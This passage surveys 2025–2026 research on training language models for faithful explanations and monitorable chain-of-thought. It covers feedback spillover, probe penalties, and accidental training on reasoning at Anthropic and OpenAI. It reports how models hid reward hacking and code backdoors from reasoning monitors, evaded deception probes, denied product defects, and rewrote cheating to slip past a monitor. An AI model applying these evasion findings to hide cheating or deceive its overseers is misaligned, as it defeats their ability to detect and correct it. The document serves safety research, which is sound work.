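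Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness directly. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The explanation should then mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, it should not. The reward is

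$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the word and the word changed the answer} \\ 1 & \text{if it does neither} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so a model couldn't do well by always or never mentioning the inserted word. They scored the models by the correlation between whether a word was influential and whether the explanation mentioned it. If a model mentions 75 of 100 influential words and 25 of 100 uninfluential ones, the correlation is 0.5. Training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If errors were equally common in both groups, explanations would have correctly mentioned or omitted the inserted word in 77% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

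The researchers also trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the word had changed their decision. The models learned to do this, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but still did not mention the influential words in their explanations. A model can therefore have usable information about its decision that it leaves out of its explanations.

A second set of experiments inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The reported scores for hints are higher, but they are identical for the two kinds of training, possibly because of a copying error. Training on random words carried over slightly to hints for Llama, with a correlation of 0.18, but not for Qwen.

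The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the inserted word. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an uninfluential word by mistake, but Cheah and colleagues warn that it may leave out context a person needs to oversee the model. The reward concerns one word, so it gives no credit for the rest of the explanation.

Training may also have changed the models' decisions. The researchers labelled words as influential based on the untrained models' answers, so some of the gain could come from decisions that moved towards those labels. They did not measure whether the decisions changed or how well the models answered the questions.

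In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and they measured performance. They added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and favoured reasoning from which another model could predict the model's answer to the question without the cue. When reasoning failed this test, the model being trained rewrote it to say that the cue had influenced the answer, and was then trained on the rewritten version. The objective did not discourage using the cue. In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was wrong but that it would defer to the user, and answered "no".

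Before training, a monitor (a model that reads the reasoning) caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this.

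The gains were much smaller for general changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral. Predictions improved by about two points, and on two of four datasets this was because the answers became more consistent, not because the reasoning became more informative. Training on cues did not help with these general changes. It also worked poorly for cues against an answer. On a score that combines detections and false alarms, monitoring improved only from 53 to 57 for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues that favoured an answer. The models seem to have learned to report only certain kinds of influence.

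### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If an explanation and a behaviour disagree, training can change either. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, made this choice explicit with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Both losses reward agreement between a rule the model states and its response to a request. Training changes the rule to fit the responses when $\lambda = 0$, and changes the responses to fit the rule when $\lambda = 1$. An ordinary trade-off weight would instead set how much agreement counts relative to the task.

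The first test of $\lambda = 0$ used a problem with a checkable answer. A model that had learned to imitate biased coins had to state each coin's probability of heads. Training with $\lambda = 0$ raised the share of variation in the model's own flips explained by its stated probabilities ($R^2$) from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins left out of that training. A model taught the true probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62.

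In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B stated rules for handling sensitive requests, such as requests for hate speech. Without training, the rules did not help predict its refusals, with an NSG of −9%. Training only the rules raised the NSG to 81%. Training only the responses cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. However, the NSG was −29%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. An equal mixture of the two kinds of training gave an NSG of 66% and a success rate of 3.5% for harmful requests. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points in every version.

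The choice of $\lambda$ therefore matters a great deal for safety, because an accurate rule may describe a model that complies with harmful requests. Such a rule is useful to an auditor but does not make the model safer. Training only the rules reduced harmful responses somewhat, even though the researchers had added a penalty to keep behaviour fixed, so rules and behaviour are hard to separate completely.

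Agreement is also easy to reach with a vague rule. Early versions of the model often settled on "be safe", a rule consistent with almost anything, for every situation. Pres and colleagues therefore required the model to name what it would and would not write. They also had several judges with different ethical outlooks assess each response, since judges disagree when a rule is vague. They caution that training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

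### Gains that do not carry over

These studies each trained and tested a particular idea of faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains on one measure carry over to others. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain, then scored the trained model with the other measures. Jingyi Sun later included the experiment in a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

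Four of the measures alter the reasoning and record how far the probability of the original answer falls:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short.
- *Adding a mistake* inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler* replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the first part without changing its meaning. Here, the probability should stay the same.

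Across three models, two datasets and two training methods, there were 144 cases in which a model was trained on one measure from this list and evaluated on another. The second measure improved in 96 of them, or two thirds, compared with the half one would expect if training had no effect on other measures. The gains were typically small. On one dataset, the two best training targets increased the average fall in probability on the other measures by only about 1.3 percentage points.

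Paraphrasing and adding a mistake seem to have conflicting effects. Training on added mistakes made paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model can learn to react to any change in its reasoning, which helps when the change is an error but hurts when the change only rewords the reasoning.

A different kind of measure tests whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning. Training on this measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general target, though it is hard to apply to mathematics or code, where unlearning a number or an operator would disrupt unrelated calculations.

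Accuracy rose in every configuration on elementary science questions, by 6% to 8% on average, and barely changed on harder logic questions. A model could improve on all the proxies for faithfulness without becoming more faithful.

### When the two rewards conflict

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) for predicting when rewards on reasoning make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. It is narrower than faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal the cheating and still be wrong about everything else.

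The framework splits the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}}(z) + R_{\text{output}}(o)$$

The first part depends only on the text of the reasoning. The second depends only on the output, so it favours whatever computation produces a good output. The prediction depends on whether a truthful description of that computation can also score well on the first part:

- The rewards are *aligned* if reasoning that scores well also leads to better outputs. An example is a reward for correct steps in a calculation.
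- They are *orthogonal* if the model can describe its computation truthfully and still get the full reasoning reward. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a true description can be in capitals.
- They are *in conflict* if no text that scores well can describe the computation that the output reward requires.

The framework predicts that monitorability falls only when the rewards are in conflict. Penalising reasoning can then hide a fault without removing it.

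Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in two environments. In one, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model had to insert a backdoor (a hidden security weakness) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They classified different pairs of rewards, then trained models on them. In both environments, monitorability dropped under the conflicting pairs and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm from rewarding reasoning.

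The framework is useful because a developer can apply it before training, but it assumes that the model's reasoning starts out transparent and that the model needs this reasoning to do the task. Without that assumption, a lack of conflict guarantees little. For example, a robot rewarded for the report "pedestrian ahead" faces no conflict in its training district, because braking for pedestrians would earn the full return and make the report true, but it can still brake for the stripes instead. The assumption also looks doubtful for driving models such as AutoVLA, whose paths hardly depend on which manoeuvre their reasons describe.

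### Shorter reasoning and less predictable answers

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often train models to write less. A reward for brevity is also an explanation objective, although it doesn't depend on the explanation's content. In the coin-flip environment, Kaufmann and colleagues classed a length penalty as conflicting with the task, and monitorability fell as predicted.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested length pressure on more realistic tasks. They trained each of three models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three methods. The first cut off any response that exceeded a fixed limit, the second rewarded the model for meeting a length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They tested the second method at three lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

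NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15. For Olmo3-7B, the method that puts a length in the prompt shortened the reasoning by around 70% and cut NSG from 38% to about 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, rewarding relative brevity shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised NSG from 30% to 33%.

Most of the losses in NSG came from less consistent answers rather than from the text. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Suppose an observer predicts 80% of answers correctly without the reasoning, and the answers vary so much that even a perfect observer would predict only 90%. NSG can then be at most 50%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by asking each question ten times. The drop in the ceiling accounted for over half of the loss in most of the settings where NSG fell. Across the 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated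 strongly with changes in the consistency of answers (0.87) and less with changes in length (0.46).

Predictions about diabetes show how this happens. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with a medium length, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still cited glucose in its reasoning, but NSG on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

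A developer who wants to know what a controller will do is worse off whether or not this counts as a loss of faithfulness. Arguably it doesn't, since glucose may still have been the main influence. Behaviour also got worse in a way that a test of mathematical accuracy could miss, because the erratic answers appeared on tasks outside the training data.

Monitorability declined less. When models adjusted their advice to a user's known views, a monitor could still detect this even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. When a medical question included a misleading remark about what most doctors believe, detection fell substantially only under the tightest length limit. These results seem compatible with the framework. Acknowledging a user's opinion takes one sentence, so a length limit rarely conflicts with it, whereas tracking a long series of coin flips takes more text.

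### How rewards on answers reach the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding or penalising only the output, as a cautious developer might do to avoid conflict, can also fail. If a penalty applies whenever the final answer mentions a certain topic, the model may mention that topic less in its reasoning too, even though no judge reads the reasoning. The researchers call this *feedback spillover*, and it has two causes.

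Training that makes one kind of text less likely in a language model's answers can have the same effect on everything else the model writes, including its reasoning, because the same weights produce all of it.

The other is conditioning. The answer depends on the reasoning before it, so some reasoning leads to better-scoring answers. Say 60% of answers mention the topic after reasoning that mentions it, and 10% after reasoning that does not. With a penalty of 1 for each mention, the first kind of reasoning leads to an average penalty of 0.6 and the second to 0.1, so training favours the second. The standard training update shows where this happens:

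$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, z)\big)\big(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{output}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for solving the task and $R_{\text{output}}$ is the penalty on the answer, written as a negative number. The penalty multiplies both gradients, including the one that adjusts the reasoning $z$.

Each cause has its own remedy. *Mind and face* uses two separate models, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so that they share no weights. *Reward targeting* removes the penalty from the part of the update that adjusts the reasoning:

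$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\,R_{\text{task}} + \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, z)\,\big(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{output}}\big)\Big]$$

The reasoning then still learns from success at the task.

The team tested both remedies on three tasks, averaging the results of ten training runs for each condition. In the first task, a model could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the solution from the program that checked it, and the penalty applied to answers that mentioned the checker. In the second, the model factored the derivatives of polynomials, and the penalty applied to answers that contained the expanded derivative. In the third, it answered questions whose correct answer it could learn only from a hint, and the penalty applied to mentioning the hint. Spillover occurred in all three tasks. The table gives the results of using both remedies together.

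| Task | Openness of the reasoning | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checker | Fully restored | Stayed high |
| Derivatives | Mostly restored | Unchanged |
| Questions with hints | About the same as without a penalty | Close to zero |

On the questions with hints, each remedy alone also kept the reasoning monitorable but reduced the reward. The remedies therefore protected both monitorability and performance in two of the three tasks. The derivative task provides weaker evidence about monitoring, because the monitored behaviour was writing the expanded derivative. When the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning, the model had changed its method, so no behaviour was hidden from the monitor.

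Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Kaufmann's co-authors, commented on an earlier note about the puzzle, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025). He pointed out that the model needed little or no reasoning to exploit the checker, and that a model trained on a single task can learn habits specific to it. The two added tasks partly answer the second point. The first still limits the result, because a model that needs to write down its steps has less freedom to leave them out.

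Reasoning can become less informative even without a penalty on the answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares models trained on a correct reward with models trained on a flawed one, such as a reward for code that passes only some of the tests. Neither reward depended on the reasoning, but training on the flawed one made the reasoning harder to monitor.

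### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to prevent this kind of decline with another reward. It measures the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning helps to predict the output once the prompt is known. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of reasoning, each followed by an output. The estimate for output $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$ is

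$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of reasoning and 0.2 on average over all 16 chains, the estimate is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the probability is 0.8 whichever chain precedes the output, the estimate is zero, because the choice of chain made no difference. The reward is proportional to this estimate, adjusted for the output's length, up to a maximum. It requires no human labels and no decision about what to monitor.

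The theory behind it gives only partial support. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information reasoning carries about the output has two parts. One concerns the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether code cheats, and the other covers everything else:

$$I_{\text{output}} = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{other}}$$

The reward increases the total information in the reasoning, but it might not increase the information a monitor needs about the property. For example, the reasoning might reveal more about the names of variables in the code but nothing about whether the code cheats.

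The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with flawed rewards. The coding task rewarded programs that passed two visible tests, the mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct, and the third, translating theorems into the proof language Lean, checked only the syntax. In mathematics and Lean, training on the task reward alone sharply reduced a monitor's accuracy. Its accuracy fell further on all three tasks when the researchers also rewarded reasoning that the monitor judged honest.

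Adding the information reward to these two kept the monitor's accuracy high, although the effect was less clear in Lean. With this reward, the model also gradually stopped cheating in the coding task, never started in mathematics, and cheated less in Lean. Strengthening the link between reasoning and output therefore seems to have improved performance on the real task, perhaps because the monitor could penalise cheating only while the reasoning revealed it.

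Another language model scored how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, from 0 to 4:

| Rewards | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mathematics scores are a reason to treat this measure with caution. Adding the monitor's reward raised the score from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. The judge seems to have responded partly to plausibility, meaning how complete the reasoning looked.

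A model could also raise its information reward by stating the answer repeatedly in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested for this with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 4% of its reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt mentioned that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, 55% did, though a judge found deliberate attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of chains. Under the ordinary prompt, accuracy was 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone, but under two prompts that described the evaluator, accuracy with the information reward was 90% or higher. A single run could produce such a gap by chance, so repeated runs are needed to determine whether the information reward lowers accuracy.

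Further training may also repair reasoning that has already become less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and to reveal less about these denials in its reasoning. After 700 more training steps with an objective that used no labels, the model disclosed defects more often, and a monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials. In one version of the training, the model denied no defects in the test's 200 scenarios.

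## Production training and the dispute over explanations as a training target

Companies that sell AI models publish little about how they train them, so evidence about explanation objectives in production comes from a few disclosures. One describes a deliberate reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a model only on the correctness and format of its answers, and the model mixed languages in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the company added a reward for keeping to one language:

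$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \frac{\text{words of reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek added a reward for the share of a model's reasoning that is in the target language. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer after reasoning that is 90% in that language earns 1.9. DeepSeek compared training with and without the language reward and found that it slightly reduced performance, but kept it because it makes the reasoning easier for people to read. The language reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is a true account of the model's computation, and DeepSeek did not report whether it affected faithfulness. Under the reward-conflict framework, the reward is probably close to orthogonal, since a model can describe its computation truthfully in any language.

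### Reasoning exposed by mistake

Other developers try to keep rewards away from the reasoning so that it remains useful for monitoring. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 stating that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic's risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

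Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two more cases. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4, apparently because it was unclear whether avoiding this was a priority.

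The 8% figure covers episodes in which the reward code could see the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. For example, a program that checks only whether a file exists gives the same reward regardless of the reasoning. But in some cases the reward code included models trained on people's preferences, which could have penalised reasoning that looked bad.

Redwood, a safety research organisation, argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of samples. For rare errors, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changes. This applies an intervention test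 to the judge instead of the model.

### Why the disclosures cannot isolate a cause

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model must complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, while earlier models had succeeded in about 0%. Exposure alone doesn't explain the increase, because Anthropic had trained one of the earlier models, Opus 4.6, with the same error. Mythos Preview is also more capable than the earlier models.

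In another test, an investigator model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. Opus 4.6 was best at keeping the password secret, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 were worse by similar amounts. The two exposed models thus performed differently, and one performed about as well as a model that Anthropic said it had not trained on its reasoning.

Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without the exposure, and Anthropic did not report such a comparison. Even the unexposed copy's reasoning would not be free of pressure. Mythos Preview first learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and the first models in this line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewards on answers can also affect the reasoning through feedback spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that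 Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that such indirect pressures matter more than the accidents.

OpenAI came closer to a controlled comparison after a similar mistake, in which language models that graded responses had seen the reasoning of several of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's investigation. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the grader's scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it reran that of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that this measure was unaffected.

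Redwood finds this evidence mostly reassuring but describes an effect that the evidence might not show. Suppose the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The grader would then lower the score in 15 of every million episodes (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the general measure stayed the same. Production training is so extensive that even this small share could amount to more training than most published experiments use. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed such statements.

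### The case against

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should never train a model on what they use to examine it. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer studies M with a technique T, his rule is to train only on X. Developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and training on T favours misbehaviour that T doesn't detect, so T stops working for that purpose.

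His main evidence is a March 2025 experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to write code while a monitor read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. Early in training, the model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. With further training, it continued to cheat but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. A developer who stopped early might therefore conclude that the method was safe.

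The experiment may have made hiding cheating unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by changing only its reasoning. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

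Mowshowitz also worries about indirect pressure. If engineers read the model's reasoning to find flaws in the training tasks and fix the ones they find, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones the model exploits without mentioning them. Training may then favour unmentioned cheating even though no reward depends on the reasoning. OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect but considered it possible. Avoiding it completely would mean never acting on what a monitor reveals, which would make the monitor much less useful.

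### How directly the score reaches the policy

Suppose a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity $h$, gives a score $p(h)$ for signs of deception. A developer who adds this score to the loss and computes gradients through the probe changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\, p(h_\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight. This directly changes the internal activity to lower the score, which can happen while the model writes exactly the same deceptive text. If the developer instead subtracts the score from the reward, standard reinforcement learning methods use the update

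$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the model's response to prompt $x$. Here $p$ is just a number that makes a response more or less likely, and no gradient passes through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) uses this distinction, from a study called *The Obfuscation Atlas*, to argue that rewards based on probes are less dangerous than critics assume.

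The indirect route still favours deceptive responses that happen to get low scores. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models could pass a coding test by writing the expected answer into the program. Some learned to present this as good engineering, which lowered the probe's score. Increasing both the probe penalty and the penalty for departing from the original model made honest solutions much more likely. With large enough penalties, honest models passed the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. Indirectness alone does not prevent deception, since OpenAI's monitor also affected the model only through the reward.

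*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. Ordinary training on a text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate teaches both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire would use interpretability tools to divide the update into labelled parts and keep only those concerning mathematics. Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns to represent the style another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against what the data rewards, though it doesn't specify an algorithm for this example.

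To reduce false statements, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model could lower the probe's score only by changing its text, not its internal activity. Together with its checking system, the trained model made false statements 58% less often than the original. The probe also still detected false statements when applied to the trained model itself. A task with no easy honest solution would be a harder test, since here the model could admit that it didn't know something.

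Steven Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's argument for language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a different design, inspired by the brain. One part of the system would learn to predict the world, and another would learn how desirable each plan is. In a delivery robot, the first part might predict that a route will frighten pedestrians. An interpretability tool would read that prediction and lower the reward, which would train only the second part to rate the route as less desirable. The reward would not directly change the first part's predictions, so it would not directly teach that part to hide them from the tool.

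Byrnes later cautioned that if the robot happens to try a frightening route that the tool doesn't recognise as frightening, the reward will make it repeat that choice. The design also requires separate parts for predictions and desires, which current language models don't have.

### Whether an independent test remains

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training uses imperfect substitutes for good behaviour, and that training on a model's internal activity should not be ruled out in advance. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may be easier to specify this way. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) develops this argument and proposes training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved measures should fail in different situations from the ones used in training.

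The post includes a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows why this matters. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model. A test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of badly behaved ones, but training can easily find ways around it. If the developer trains against the test, every model may learn to pass, and a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being well behaved. If the developer instead trains without the test and discards the models that fail, the chance becomes

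$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

The more often a developer uses the test to choose between models, the less protection it provides, because repeated selection would eventually favour models that pass by luck.

Good detectors can remain effective under some conditions when they are used in training. The April post describes an experiment in which models trained by reinforcement learning with a lie detector lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. In another experiment, researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden security flaws into code. They used one monitor that read only the code and another that also read the model's reasoning. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either monitor when it was used alone, but not when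 both were used together. These results suggest that a model may find it hard to evade several different checks at once, but a developer still needs another check to know whether the model has evaded them.

Bronson Schoen replies to Nanda that the essential question is whether developers still have a check they haven't trained on. Developers who train on answers can still examine the reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can examine internal activity. If they train on internal activity too and the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them there. Nanda answers that developers can test internal activity in many ways. If one kind of probe stops working, a more flexible probe or a probe for another concept may still work.

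*The Obfuscation Atlas* offers some support for both sides. Before training, general deception probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly, scoring about 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the coding task, the score fell to between 0.38 and 0.66, even without a probe penalty. Models had also become more likely to describe hard-coding the expected answers as acceptable. A new probe trained on examples from the task scored 1.00, so the models still contained the information needed to tell honest and deceptive responses apart. But training that probe required examples of this form of cheating, which a developer who doesn't know about the cheating won't have.

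Keeping a test out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will continue to work. A penalty may also make matters worse. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text without triggering a probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when they gave the original and trained models identical text, so that part must have come from changes in the models' internal activity. The models had no honest way to earn the reward, so the pressure to evade the probe was unusually strong.

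Anthropic describes a system that keeps its final test, development evaluations and training data separate. It reserves its training monitors, audits and monitoring of deployed models for the final test. When one of these reveals a problem, engineers build a simpler evaluation of it and use that to develop a solution. The training data for the solution comes from a third source. The final test still influences training indirectly, because it determines which problems the engineers work on.

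Anthropic also tested how hard one of its monitors is to evade. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheating strategies. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected examples once to make them less obvious, the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the strategies fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor, but the test gives some idea of what could happen if it did.

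### Interpretability tools in post-training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested ideas close to Goodfire's on ordinary training data. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to favour the preferred responses in Dolci, a public dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. Their tools included probes and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into many features that researchers can label, such as "bold text".

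The researchers first used these features to predict what the model would learn from the data. Across groups of features, their overall predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's responses changed, and their predictions of changes that depended on the type of prompt accounted for 58%. Using the tools, they found that some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and tests confirmed that training on the dataset made models refuse harmful requests less often.

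The researchers then tried to change what the models learned. One method removed examples or words that expressed an unwanted concept. Another changed the reward to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ is a tool's score for how strongly response $y$ expresses the concept. A third, activation steering, added a direction representing the concept to the model's internal activity during training. The effects on behaviour varied:

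- *Safety.* Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also preserved much of the improvement in general ability from the original training.
- *Formatting.* Several methods reduced bold text, emojis and tables, but targeting one of these often reduced the others too.
- *Narrow habits.* The researchers targeted four habits, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. All four declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.
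- *Playfulness.* A larger weight made the model more playful, while its general ability fell roughly in proportion.

In the safety experiments, adding a "refusal" direction to the model's internal activity before training made it refuse more often. The direction had less effect after the researchers used it to steer the preferred responses during training, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly solved the problem. The researchers suggest that training counteracted the steering because the data was teaching the model to comply. The direction kept more of its effect when they steered the rejected responses instead. Mowshowitz's warning therefore applied much less to steering the rejected responses than to steering the preferred ones.

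The researchers measured success by searching for formatting in the text, running standard sets of harmful and harmless requests, and using other language models to rate responses. These tests were separate from the interpretability tools used in training, so they are good evidence that behaviour changed. Goodfire recommends reserving a different interpretability tool to check whether the models' internal activity remains equally informative, but the experiments did not do this. The responses used in training also came from a fixed dataset, so the models could not discover new ways of cheating, which is what worries critics most.

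### What is lost if the tests fail

The two sides also disagree about how valuable the tools at risk are. Mowshowitz would accept substantially higher computing costs to keep reasoning monitorable, because a developer can't safely give important work to a model without knowing when it cheats. Nanda replied to Schoen that a chain of thought is easy to read and clearly useful, while probes, which test a model's internal activity, had so far done little of importance beyond detecting misuse. On this view, damaging a probe would do less harm than damaging the chain of thought.

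*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* also argues that training on reasoning is more dangerous than training on probes. If the penalty moves a computation out of the text and into internal activity, no monitor that reads the text can find it. After training on one probe, a developer can still try probes built from other data or from other layers of the network. The post cautions that these probes may share the first one's weaknesses, and researchers don't yet know how often they do.

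Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning fully reports its thinking. It claims only that a long chain of dependent steps probably has to appear in the text, which makes complex plans hard to hide. Exposing the reasoning to training could therefore lead a model to omit a short thought, such as a suspicion of being tested, without enabling it to plan a complex attack in secret. Redwood Research notes that the immediate loss was limited because Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning, but it considers the incidents serious because similar mistakes could invalidate the tests that developers will use to judge more dangerous models.

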